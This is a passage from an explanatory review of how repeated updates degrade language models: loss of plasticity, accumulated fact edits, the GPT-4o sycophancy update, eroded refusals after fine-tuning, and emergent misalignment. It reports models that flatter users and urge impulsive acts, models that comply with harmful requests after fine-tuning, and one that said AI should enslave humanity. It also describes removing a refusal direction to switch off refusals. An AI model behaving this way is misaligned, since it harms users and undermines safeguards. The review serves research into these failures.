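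Predictions for models above 314 million weights extrapolate beyond the sizes tested. A model with 1 billion weights is three times as large as the largest one tested, and a model with 7 billion is 22 times as large. Even within the tested range, the onset triples between 39 and 53 million weights and then stays the same up to 83 million.

The exponent is uncertain too. Its standard error is 0.10, and with only eight data points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.58 to 1.08. That range includes 1, which would mean that the onset grows in proportion to model size, without diminishing returns. The researchers also fitted a straight line, which gives an onset of 372 tasks for a model with 1 billion weights, almost the same as the power law, and a logarithmic curve, which gives 127. The power law was the most accurate when they predicted each model's onset from the other seven.

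They point out that the law is consistent with the work on overtraining. Springer and colleagues saw harm in the 1-billion-weight OLMo beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens, but none in a 7-billion-weight version trained on up to 3 trillion. The law predicts harm to the larger model starting at about 9 trillion. The agreement is encouraging but weak, because the overtraining results combine forgetting with loss of plasticity and come from a different kind of training data.

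### Suspected causes

Weights tend to grow during long training, which can slow learning, but this growth does not match the timing of the decline in the Zyphra models. Modern language models rescale the numbers that pass between layers to a standard size, so doubling all the weights in a layer may leave the model's output unchanged. A training step of the same length then changes the weights half as much in proportion, so learning slows. The Zyphra model with 106 million weights began to decline in the eighth cycle, and its average weight shrank from then until the twentieth. In the model with 53 million, the weights grew throughout the first seven cycles, while the model was still getting better at learning Vietnamese.

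Dormant units are another possible cause. A unit is one of the many small calculations in a layer, and it is dormant when its output stays close to zero for almost any input. Little or no gradient reaches the weights that feed a dormant unit, so it may never recover. When Dohare and colleagues trained a network on 800 versions of a digit-recognition task, each with the pixels in a different scrambled order, up to a quarter of its units became dormant. In the Zyphra model with 53 million weights, over 95% of the units in one layer became dormant. But in the model with 12 million weights, which had the most severe loss of plasticity of the three models examined in detail, the share of dormant units stopped rising after the fifth cycle while the loss of plasticity kept getting worse.

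Language models also contain attention heads, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to the calculation for the current one. A head can collapse, drawing almost entirely on a few tokens, or become diffuse, averaging over nearly all of them. Either way, its output carries less information specific to the text. The Zyphra researchers found whole layers in each state. Collapsed heads became more common in the model with 53 million weights and less common in the one with 106 million, although both models lost plasticity. Diffuse heads increased before the decline in the largest of the three models and after it in the smallest.

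These measurements are correlations, and each model may have a different mix of several kinds of damage. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier research for describing such symptoms, often without explaining why gradient descent fails to recover from them.

In *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026) used an intervention to test whether the output layer is a cause. This layer is a matrix W that turns the model's final internal numbers into a score for every token. During training, the error signal g is 1 minus the model's probability for the correct token, and 0 minus its probability for each other token. The earlier layers receive this signal only as Wᵀg. Suppose a model gives two tokens a probability of 50% each and the first is correct. The signal that reaches the earlier layers is then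 half the difference between the two tokens' rows in W. If previous training has made those rows almost identical, hardly any signal gets through, and the earlier layers can barely learn to tell the tokens apart.

Ren and colleagues measured the ratio ‖Wᵀg‖²/‖g‖² while they trained a model on about 100 million tokens of medical research text. The ratio fell for mathematics, programming and general questions but stayed fairly steady for medical text. Later versions of the model also learned the three unrelated subjects more slowly, but not medicine. Restoring the original output layer recovered much of the lost speed, and restoring the last four layers as well helped only a little more. This result is stronger evidence than a correlation that the output layer contributes to the loss, but the layer explains only part of it because recovery was incomplete.

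### Remedies

Weight decay counters growth by subtracting η · λ · w from each weight w at each step, which pulls the weight slightly towards zero. The strength, λ, is usually 0.1 for language models. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained models of up to 4 billion weights with different values of λ and fine-tuned them on 12 tasks. The best results on reasoning tasks came from a λ of 1.0 after pretraining on 20 tokens per weight, and 0.3 after 140 tokens per weight. In the longer runs, a λ of 0.1 gave a lower pretraining loss, so a developer who judged only by that loss would have chosen the model that fine-tuned worse. They compared models after one round of fine-tuning and did not test whether stronger decay also prevents a decline over many rounds.

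In the ImageNet series, a similar penalty on large weights kept a small network improving for at least 5,000 tasks. Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk, but there the penalty made the weights so small that the robot could not settle on a good way of moving.

Their own method, continual backpropagation, resets idle units. It scores each unit by a running average of the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights, and at long intervals it replaces the lowest-scoring unit. The new unit gets random incoming weights, so it can start learning, and outgoing weights of zero, so it does not affect the network's output until training changes them. In the experiment with 100 image classes, the method replaced about one unit in the final 512-unit layer every 200 steps and eliminated the loss of plasticity.

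Added noise can also make idle units active again. Shrink and Perturb reduces all the weights a little at each step and adds small random changes. It almost completely prevented the decline on the scrambled digits, but only with the right amount of noise, since too little had no effect and too much made the loss worse. Noise could be riskier in a language model after long pretraining, given how sensitive the overtrained models were to random changes.

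Several common training techniques worsened the loss of the ability to learn in these small networks. One was Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight. Developers train most language models with a variant of it. The most reliable remedy is to retrain from scratch, but this takes a lot of compute.

### Models of practical size

OLMo-1B is the largest model in which the evidence suggests that ordinary pretraining caused a loss of plasticity, and some of its decline was forgetting. Zyphra's *Plasticity Loss in Continual Learning* notes that the losses in its experiments generally began after the amount of training that makes the best use of a fixed computing budget, commonly put at about 20 tokens per weight. The Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights was trained far beyond that, on 15 trillion tokens, and the fitted law would put the onset of loss at about 10 trillion. For a model with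 70 billion weights, the law gives about 60 trillion tokens, four times Llama 3's training set. If the extrapolation holds, small models with very long training are the most likely to lose plasticity, and even in them the first effect would be slightly slower learning.

However, the law may be a poor guide to fine-tuning. Ren and colleagues saw slower learning after only 100 million tokens, a fiftieth of the number in a single Zyphra task. They trained on text from one specialist field, and learning slowed only in other subjects. A developer who repeatedly fine-tunes a model on narrow material might therefore see this slowdown much earlier than the model's size suggests. A short extra fine-tuning run on an unrelated task after each update would detect it.

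## Accumulated edits to stored facts

Fine-tuning is a slow way to correct a single wrong fact, and it can damage much else in the model. A weight edit is the closest equivalent to a software patch. One edit usually works well, but facts keep changing, so a developer who relies on edits must make many in the same weights, and their side effects accumulate.

### How ROME changes one fact

The best-known method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where a model recalls a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle". Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. They then restored the clean numbers at one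 token and one layer at a time. Restoring them at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points.

Most of this effect came from the feed-forward blocks in the middle layers. Each block has two weight matrices, and Meng and colleagues treat the second one, W, as a memory. The first matrix produces a list of numbers k, the key, which represents the subject. W turns the key into another list, the value Wk, which holds what the model has stored about that subject. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, an edit must change W so that it returns a new value v for the same key.

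The software finds k by running the model on the subject's name after 50 short random texts and averaging the results. It finds v by gradient descent on the value itself, with the weights held still, until the model answers "Paris". A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to the old ones. A single calculation then changes the matrix:

W_new = W + (v − Wk) · (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

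Here C is the sum of qqᵀ over many keys q from Wikipedia text, so it records which directions keys commonly take. The added term is a column of numbers times a row of numbers, which mathematicians call a rank-one matrix. Multiplying by k confirms that the edited key returns the new value:

W_new k = Wk + (v − Wk) · (kᵀC⁻¹k) / (kᵀC⁻¹k) = v

For any other key q, the output changes by (v − Wk) times the fraction kᵀC⁻¹q / kᵀC⁻¹k. This edit adds less total squared error on the sampled keys than any other edit that makes k return v. But the fraction is rarely zero, so the output for nearly every other fact in the matrix shifts a little.

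Minimising the total error keeps the outputs for common keys close to their original values but allows larger changes for rare ones. The two-weight model from the discussion of forgetting gives an example. It originally gave 2 for the input (1, 1). Ordinary training to make it give 0 for (1, 0) lowered that answer to 1. Suppose that the sample for C contains (1, 1) nine times and (1, −1) once. ROME's formula then changes the weights from (1, 1) to (0, 1.8). The model now gives 0 for (1, 0), as required, and 1.8 for the common input (1, 1), which is much closer to 2. But its output for the rare input (1, −1) moves from 0 to −1.8.

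### How researchers score edits

Most studies use two collections of facts, CounterFact and ZsRE. CounterFact contains false statements, such as one that puts the Space Needle in Paris, so every edit has to override something the model has learned. An edit succeeds if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. A neighbour score measures how often the model still prefers the true answer for related facts, such as the location of other buildings in Seattle. ZsRE consists of questions with true answers, and the model must rank the exact answer first.

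A model that produces noise will prefer the new answer to the old one about half the time, so its success score is about 50% on CounterFact, for both edits and neighbouring facts, but about zero on ZsRE. A CounterFact score of 60% may therefore come from a model that is almost useless.

A high ZsRE score can also be misleading because the benchmark tests edited facts as questions. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) found in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* that about 70% of the facts they successfully edited as questions did not carry over to sentence completions. After one edit, a model answered "Harvard University" when asked where Herb Pomeroy went to college, but completed "Herb Pomeroy attended the college of" with "Oxford University".

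### Gradual loss and abrupt collapse

Gupta and colleagues edited GPT2-XL and the 6-billion-weight GPT-J one CounterFact statement at a time. No two edits shared a subject, so none should have undone another. At first, ROME succeeded with almost every edit, but the neighbour score fell steadily, the model forgot some earlier edits, and its results on ordinary language tests declined. Then a single edit, somewhere between the 100th and the 1,000th, caused the model to forget nearly all the edited facts, fail the language tests and stop responding to editing.

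Destructive changes called disabling edits moved the edited layer, on average, about 400 times as far from its original weights as normal edits did. A disabling edit also broke a fresh model when it was the first edit, so the damage could not have come from accumulated edits.

MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads each change over several layers, lasted longer. GPT-J edited with MEMIT forgot about a third as many facts as it did with ROME, and collapsed after roughly 1,400 edits. The edits that triggered the collapse did not cause one in a fresh model, which suggests that damage had accumulated from earlier edits.

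MEND failed much sooner. It uses a small additional network trained to convert the gradient for one example into a change in the weights. Huang, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *VLKEB*, tested it on models that answer questions about pictures. A single edit succeeded at least 98% of the time, but when edits were made in series, the models' outputs stopped being numbers after 50 edits in BLIP2-OPT, about 20 in LLaVA and about 14 in MiniGPT-4. Huang and colleagues explain that MEND learns to edit the original weights, and each edit takes the model further from them.

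### A mistake in the original ROME code

Much of the alarm about sudden collapse came from ROME, and there the main cause turned out to be a programming mistake. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found nothing in the method's mathematics that called for such huge changes, so they read the code. In some places it used the averaged key k, as the formula requires. In others it used p, the key for the plain prompt without any random text:

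change = (v − Wp) · (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹p)

The formula's denominator is always positive when both keys are k. If the keys differ, it can come close to zero, and dividing by it then makes the change very large. The plain prompt still returns exactly v, so an edit that disabled the model counted as a success.

The corrected version uses k throughout. After 5,000 successive edits to GPT-J, 97.9% of the edits held, compared with 62.4% under the original code. Neither GPT-J nor GPT2-XL collapsed with the corrected version, so the mistake seems to account for all of ROME's abrupt collapses in these tests. Two of the three researchers had also worked on the earlier study, which described disabling edits as a fundamental limitation of ROME.

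The gradual loss remained. The neighbour score was 80.6% when the team applied each of the 5,000 edits to a fresh copy of GPT-J, but 59.5% when they applied the edits in sequence. After the sequential edits, the model preferred the true answers by an average margin of only 0.16 percentage points. The finding also doesn't explain MEMIT's collapse, since the team corrected and tested only ROME. MEMIT later collapsed on a newer model in another group's experiments, so one faulty program does not account for every abrupt failure.

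### Keeping edits away from known facts

AlphaEdit, from Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tries to prevent interference entirely. Let K₀ be a matrix whose columns are the keys of facts to preserve. The method multiplies each change Δ by a projection matrix P, which removes every component that would act on those keys. Since PK₀ = 0,

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

and the preserved facts return their old values however large the edit is. An added penalty discourages changes to the facts from earlier edits.

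In the two-weight model, protecting (1, 1) alone leaves one free direction, and the edit moves the weights to (0, 2), which replay would also have found. Protecting (1, −1) as well leaves no free direction, so no edit is possible. Real layers have thousands of directions, but Fang and colleagues estimate K₀ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, which leave hardly any direction completely unused. They therefore treat a direction as free if its measured use is below a small threshold, which makes the guarantee approximate. The guarantee also doesn't cover facts whose keys differ from those in the sample.

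After 2,000 edits to the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, made in batches of 100, 98.9% of the edits from the CounterFact dataset held with the AlphaEdit method, compared with 65.7% with MEMIT, an earlier method. On the ZsRE dataset, the figures were 94.5% and 34.6%. AlphaEdit still affected facts it was not meant to change. On CounterFact, the model's score on facts about similar subjects fell from 89.5% before editing to 67.9% afterward.

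In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) obtained nearly the same scores as the original paper on edited and neighbouring facts. But the edited models generated incoherent text, and the researchers could not tell whether the editing or the published code caused this. The method also worked on Qwen2.5 but failed on Phi-3 and Gemma 2. Gemma 2 rescales the edited block's output, which may break the method's assumption that a change to the matrix reaches the rest of the model unaltered.

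Suresh and Hariharan then continued to 10,000 edits. At 5,000, only 48% to 49% of the edits held in each of the four models they tested, which is what a broken model would score. Yet at 10,000 edits GPT-J scored 97.8%. At most 217 edits had failed by then, so at least 4,783 of the first 5,000 held, about twice as many as were measured at 5,000. More editing is unlikely to have repaired the failed edits. A measurement error at 5,000 seems more likely, and Suresh and Hariharan raise the possibility of an artefact.

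The decline of Llama 3 is better established. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 over the 10,000 edits. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also reports that Llama 3's general abilities collapsed after 8,000 edits with AlphaEdit.

### Damage to the strongest patterns

Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse to damage in a small part of each matrix. They use singular value decomposition, the same tool that Abro and Tahir used to repair fine-tuned models, but apply it to the model's own weights:

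W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term measures how far the input points in the direction vᵢ, multiplies that by the strength σᵢ, and outputs the result in the direction uᵢ. The terms run from strongest to weakest.

In Llama 3, the strongest patterns alone, which make up only 5% of the total strength, recovered 62.6% of the model's original performance on four language tests. Random changes to these patterns did severe damage, while random changes of the same size to the weakest patterns did almost none.

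The team then made 2,000 MEMIT edits in 20 rounds of 100. Scores held up for about ten rounds and collapsed almost completely by the twentieth. Over the same period, the strongest directions gradually turned until they were nearly at right angles to where they started. The team's overall measure of these patterns dropped sharply only after round 15, when performance was already falling, so the timing doesn't match perfectly.

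Their remedy, REVIVE, offers a more direct test. It takes the change ΔW that any editing method proposes and splits it into parts:

ΔW = Σ αᵢⱼ · uᵢvⱼᵀ

It then deletes every part in which uᵢ or vⱼ is one of the strongest patterns, which by default make up the top 10% of total strength. For 100 MEMIT edits to Llama 3, this added about 16 seconds to a run of nearly 14 minutes.

After 10,000 edits to Llama 3 with MEMIT alone, 62.3% of the CounterFact edits held. Adding REVIVE raised this to 95.6%, and it raised the score on ZsRE from 0.1% to 83.5%. Models edited with REVIVE also kept an average of 86% of their performance on general language tests, whereas with MEMIT alone that performance had fallen close to zero after 3,000 edits.

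This is good evidence that sparing the strongest patterns prevents collapse, though REVIVE also limits how large the weights become. Over 10,000 MEMIT edits, one standard measure of a GPT-J matrix's size grew about 200-fold without REVIVE and by 55% with it. The results don't separate the two effects, but the random changes of equal size suggest that direction matters apart from size.

Deleting part of an edit weakens it, because the edited key no longer returns exactly v. Protecting 30% of the total strength instead of 10% raised the neighbour score from 62.2% to 71.9%, but the share of CounterFact edits that held fell from 95.6% to 88.9%, and from 84.6% to 67.6% when the prompts were rephrased.

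### Storing edits outside the weights

Another approach leaves the model's weights unchanged, so adding an edit can't distort anything stored in them. SERAC keeps a list of edits and uses a small classifier to compare each question with them. If an edit seems relevant, a second model answers using that edit. Otherwise, the original model answers. The drawback is that every answer depends on the classifier.

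As the list of edits grew in Huang and colleagues' tests on picture questions, SERAC kept answering correctly when a question had the stored wording, but it retrieved the wrong edit more often when the question was rephrased. The classifier also failed to separate similar cases. After a single edit, answers to unrelated text questions stayed the same almost every time, but fewer than 5% of answers about similar pictures did. MEND, which changes the weights, left 79% to 93% of the answers about similar pictures unchanged.

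SERAC therefore avoids the risk of breaking the original model, but it can route a question incorrectly. It also has to run an additional model, while AlphaEdit and REVIVE add no computation after an edit. Newer methods such as GRACE and WISE also store edits outside the original weights, but neither Huang and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested them.

### How many edits a model withstands

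The table compares the longer experiments. It includes two methods from 2025, NSE and DeltaEdit, which Zhang and colleagues also tested. NSE limits each edit to the units most active for the fact being edited, and DeltaEdit steers each edit away from the directions of earlier ones. All figures are percentages except the number of edits.

| Method and model | Edits | CounterFact edits that held | ZsRE edits that held | Neighbour score | Source |
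|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 before editing | 0 | 7.0 | 35.7 | 89.7 | Zhang and colleagues |
| MEND, GPT-J | 50 | 54.0 | 2.4 | 54.0 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Corrected ROME, GPT-J | 5,000 | 97.9 | Not tested | 59.5 | Gupta and colleagues |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 | 2,000 | 98.9 | 94.5 | 67.9 | Fang and colleagues |
| DeltaEdit, Llama 3 | 3,000 | 98.6 | 94.9 | 78.7 | Zhang and colleagues |
| MEMIT with REVIVE, Llama 3 | 10,000 | 95.6 | 83.5 | 62.2 | Zhang and colleagues |
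| NSE with REVIVE, Llama 3 | 20,000 | 98.5 | 93.9 | 61.8 | Zhang and colleagues |

Judged by the edited facts alone, the best combination withstood 20,000 edits on CounterFact and 19,086 on ZsRE, which is where the tests stopped. CounterFact has only about 22,000 statements in all. The tests of general ability stopped at 10,000 edits. The neighbour score of 61.8% is less encouraging, since a broken model would get 50%.

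The edit counts are also not directly comparable. The 20,000 edits came in batches of 100, so the weights changed 200 times, while DeltaEdit changed them 3,000 times, once for each fact. None of these models has more than 8 billion weights, so large commercial models might behave differently.

A single change in the world can require more than one edit. Huang and colleagues edited models to recognise the person in a picture as somebody else, then asked about that other person, for instance which country he plays football in. Accuracy on such questions was 29% to 40% after editing with MEND, compared with an average of 37% for the unedited models. It rose by 15 to 39 percentage points when they edited the related fact as well. A developer who replaces the name of a company's chief executive may therefore also have to edit the answers that depend on it, and the number of edits grows faster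 than the number of facts that have changed.

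## Changes in behaviour that the update did not target

An update can achieve its purpose and leave the model's knowledge intact, yet change how the model responds to users. Companies train chatbots to be honest and to refuse dangerous requests, and later training with another aim can weaken these behaviours. OpenAI has described one such case in detail.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the update was meant to make the model's default personality feel more intuitive. But the model became sycophantic: it tried to please users even when this did not help them. OpenAI's later post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

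OpenAI finishes such updates with reinforcement learning, scoring each answer on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

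An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. The main signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while two new signals each score the frank answer 0.3 and the flattering one 0.9. If only one new signal is added and it makes up 20% of the total score, the frank answer still scores higher, at 0.70 to 0.58. If both are added with a 20% share each, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.66 to 0.60, and training strengthens flattery.

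The results of tests before release were generally good. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group of users given the new version with those of other users, people seemed to like the new version. But such a test relies partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that had been used in training, so it was poorly suited to detecting a model that had learned to win approval. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk, and the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results and later called this the wrong decision.

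On the night of Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has not published an experiment that separates the effects of the individual training changes, so its explanation of how they combined remains a plausible guess. In the Claude Code incident, by contrast, the causes were outside the model's weights.

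### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests, even when the new training data contain nothing related to safety. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets made models less safe, though less so than fine-tuning on harmful ones. Deliberate attacks can remove refusals almost completely. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites an experiment in which attacked models refused only about 1% of unsafe instructions.

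Newer models have the same weakness. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models with 4 to 8 billion weights on general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension, in that order. The share of harmful test requests that Qwen2.5 complied with rose from 2.1% before fine-tuning to an average of 36.7% over the four stages, and Llama 3.1's share rose from 3.2% to 44.2%. Some of the change was intentional, because the researchers put the general instructions first to reduce excessive refusals.

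The order of training also affects how often a model complies with harmful requests. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) fine-tuned two models on three harmless tasks in all six possible orders, with 5,000 examples per task. The table shows the percentage of 240 harmful requests that Llama 3 complied with after each round.

| Order of tasks | Original | First round | Second round | Third round |
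|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, German summaries, science questions | 5.8 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 43.3 |
| Science questions, German summaries, code | 5.8 | 10.4 | 22.1 | 19.6 |
| German summaries, code, science questions | 5.8 | 28.7 | 30.4 | 52.1 |
| Code, science questions, German summaries | 5.8 | 30.4 | 34.6 | 33.8 |
| German summaries, science questions, code | 5.8 | 28.7 | 38.8 | 24.6 |
| Science questions, code, German summaries | 5.8 | 10.4 | 22.1 | 27.9 |

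Training on science questions raised the rate of harmful compliance by 4.6 percentage points when it came first, but by 12.9 or 21.7 points when it came last. A developer who tested that dataset on a fresh model would therefore underestimate its effect on a model that had already been updated. The rate doesn't rise at every step, since training on code last lowered it from 38.8% to 24.6% in one sequence. But it ended above its original level in all six orders. The same was true of the other model, Mistral, whose average rate rose from 52.1% to 68.7%.

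Llama also became more willing to answer harmless requests that sound dangerous. It originally refused 72.4% of an especially difficult set of these requests, but after the three tasks it refused 12.3% on average. Some users would welcome this change, but it suggests that fine-tuning weakened the model's general tendency to refuse, along with the refusals that the developer wanted to keep.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, tested a longer series by fine-tuning Llama 2 on medicine, law, code, finance and science. Its safety score, an average of measures of refusal, truthfulness and lack of bias, fell from 91.4 to 24.9 over the five rounds. The score deserves caution because a starting value of 91.4 requires a truthfulness score of at least 74%, even with perfect scores on the other two measures, whereas the newer models that Bach and colleagues fine-tuned scored 38% to 50% on a test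 of the same name. Unlike Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, Guo and colleagues found that the order of the first three tasks made little difference.

Most of these models are small. Thede and colleagues also tested much larger ones and found that DPO, which trains on pairs of responses, had a milder effect. On legal data, DPO reduced refusals of unsafe requests by 7.1% in the Llama models and 1.1% in the Qwen models, with no clear relation to model size.

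### Why refusals may be fragile

One explanation is that refusal depends on very little of what a model calculates. For each token, a layer produces a list of numbers called activations, which can be treated as a point in space. Researchers average the activations for harmful requests, subtract the average for harmless ones, and call the result r the refusal direction. They can remove it from any activation x while the model runs:

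x_new = x − r̂ (r̂ · x)

Here r̂ is r scaled to length 1, and r̂ · x measures how far x extends in that direction. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado cite an experiment by Arditi and colleagues on 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights, in which this step nearly eliminated refusals of harmful requests, and adding the direction made the models refuse.

If refusals depend so heavily on one direction, a small change to it could do a lot of damage. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) measured the direction in three models and found that it turned throughout fine-tuning, with the largest shift early on. This is consistent with *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), which found that fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples substantially disrupted refusals.

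However, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that a model can refuse either more or less often when the direction turns. They measured the turn by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. After ordinary fine-tuning, Mistral's direction had a similarity of 0.74 to the original, and the model complied with 69.6% of harmful requests. When they mixed examples of refusals into the training, the similarity was 0.72, but the model complied with only 1.0% of harmful requests.

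Removing the refusal direction also affected some models less than others. It eliminated 69% of the original Llama's refusals and 42% of the original Mistral's. In the Llama model trained with added refusals, it eliminated only 6%, even though the researchers recalculated the direction for that model. Its refusals must have depended mostly on something else. A developer therefore can't confirm that a model is safe by checking that its refusal direction has not changed.

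Another explanation is that pretraining uses vastly more text than safety training, so further training pulls a model back towards its pretrained behaviour. Ji and colleagues made this argument, and Bach and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning models on either the fifth of a dataset with the largest gradients or a fifth with mid-sized gradients. The large-gradient examples were mostly tasks with short answers, where the chat model would have written a longer reply. Training on them left Llama's output closer to that of its pretrained version, with a divergence of 0.51 instead of 0.68, and made it comply with more harmful requests.

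The link is suggestive but weak, because the large gradients pointed only slightly more towards the pretrained weights than the medium-sized ones did, and only in the last layer. *When Safety Routing Breaks* also shows that training can damage safety even without examples whose gradients conflict strongly with it. Avoiding such examples reduced one model's rate of harmful compliance from 83% to 54%, but the rate had been zero before fine-tuning, so much of the damage seems to come from changing the weights at all.

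### Emergent misalignment

Harmless fine-tuning mainly makes a model more likely to help people who ask for something harmful. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that narrow training could also make a model's answers to innocent questions hostile or dangerous, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models on programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one of the models' answers to unrelated questions was that AI should enslave humanity. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a Qwen programming model with 32 billion weights, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

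Two comparisons helped to narrow down the cause of the broad misalignment. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce it, so programming examples alone were not the cause. The misalignment largely disappeared when the user in the training examples requested the insecure code for a security course, which changed the apparent intention but left the code nearly identical.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work by Turner, Soligo and colleagues that reproduced the effect across model families, sizes and training methods, even when the update added only a rank-one matrix, as a ROME edit does. Training data on subjects other than programming can also cause it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical advice made two models more self-interested and more willing to comply with harmful requests. Fine-tuning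 on correct advice had a much smaller effect.

But the size of the effect varies a lot. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that it was sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. A few good examples at first appeared to realign the misaligned models almost immediately, but this depended largely on differences in response length. When the researchers made the lengths comparable, they could repeatedly misalign and realign the same models.

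Small effects are also hard to distinguish from noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* gives the example of a misalignment rate rising from 0.4% to 0.9%. If each version gave 1,000 answers, there would be 4 bad answers before the update and 9 after. Chance alone would split 13 bad answers at least that unevenly about a quarter of the time, and mistakes by the AI model that judges the answers add further uncertainty.

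### A general character or eroded training

Many researchers suspect that fine-tuning on insecure code affects answers about humanity because pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of writer, and fine-tuning changes which kind it imitates. Suppose a model starts with a probability of 99.9% that it should write as a well-meaning character and 0.1% that it should write as a malicious one. The well-meaning character writes insecure code in 5% of cases, by mistake, and the malicious one in 95%. Each insecure example then multiplies the odds of the malicious character by 19. After three examples, the malicious character has a probability of 87%, which affects the model's answers on every subject.

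If the user has asked for insecure code for a course, both characters would supply it, so the training example leaves the odds unchanged. This matches the result of the second comparison. Gradient descent doesn't literally calculate these odds, and the calculation leaves out a third possibility, a well-meaning character who is careless only about security. That character would fit the training data just as well, so the explanation still has to account for why models don't learn that character instead.

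*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) offers the most direct evidence for a shared character. The researchers found a small set of directions in a model's activations that existed before any fine-tuning and were common to four unrelated kinds of harmful training data. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning lowered the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model, without any training, produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of cases. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning could predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards.

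*Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead attributes the effect to the erosion of earlier safety training. This would link it to the loss of refusals, which harmful data also cause. But erosion alone has trouble explaining why training on nearly identical code does much less damage when the examples say the code is for a course. It also doesn't explain how adding a few directions to a model's activations can make it misaligned without any harmful training.

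A single malicious character can't fully explain emergent misalignment either. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that different fine-tuned models misbehave in qualitatively different ways, and describes the cause as still contested. It proposes measuring eight kinds of misbehaviour before and after fine-tuning, with a matched harmless dataset for each harmful one, and reporting refusals separately. Many earlier tests measured only the finished model, so they could not distinguish new misbehaviour from faults that were already there. For now, the evidence favours general drift as the explanation for the loss of refusals after harmless training, and a change of character as the explanation for much of emergent misalignment.

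### Defences over several updates

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that harmless examples that weaken refusals pass the filters designed to catch harmful content, so a developer can't simply filter them out. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats this weakening as a case of forgetting and applies remedies such as replay. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested two forms of replay over three rounds. Both added the same 500 examples (350 harmful requests and 150 harmless ones that looked suspicious) to each task's 5,000. One form trained the model on suitable responses to these requests, and the other used a kind of distillation, training the model to match the output of a frozen copy of the original.

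The table gives averages over three task orders. "Harmful" is the percentage of harmful requests the model complied with, and "refused" is the percentage of difficult harmless requests it refused.

| Training | Mistral, harmful | Mistral, refused | Llama 3, harmful | Llama 3, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 72.4 |
| No replay | 69.6 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 11.1 |
| Suitable responses | 1.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 77.2 |
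| Matching the original | 46.7 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 74.9 |
| Both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 72.3 |

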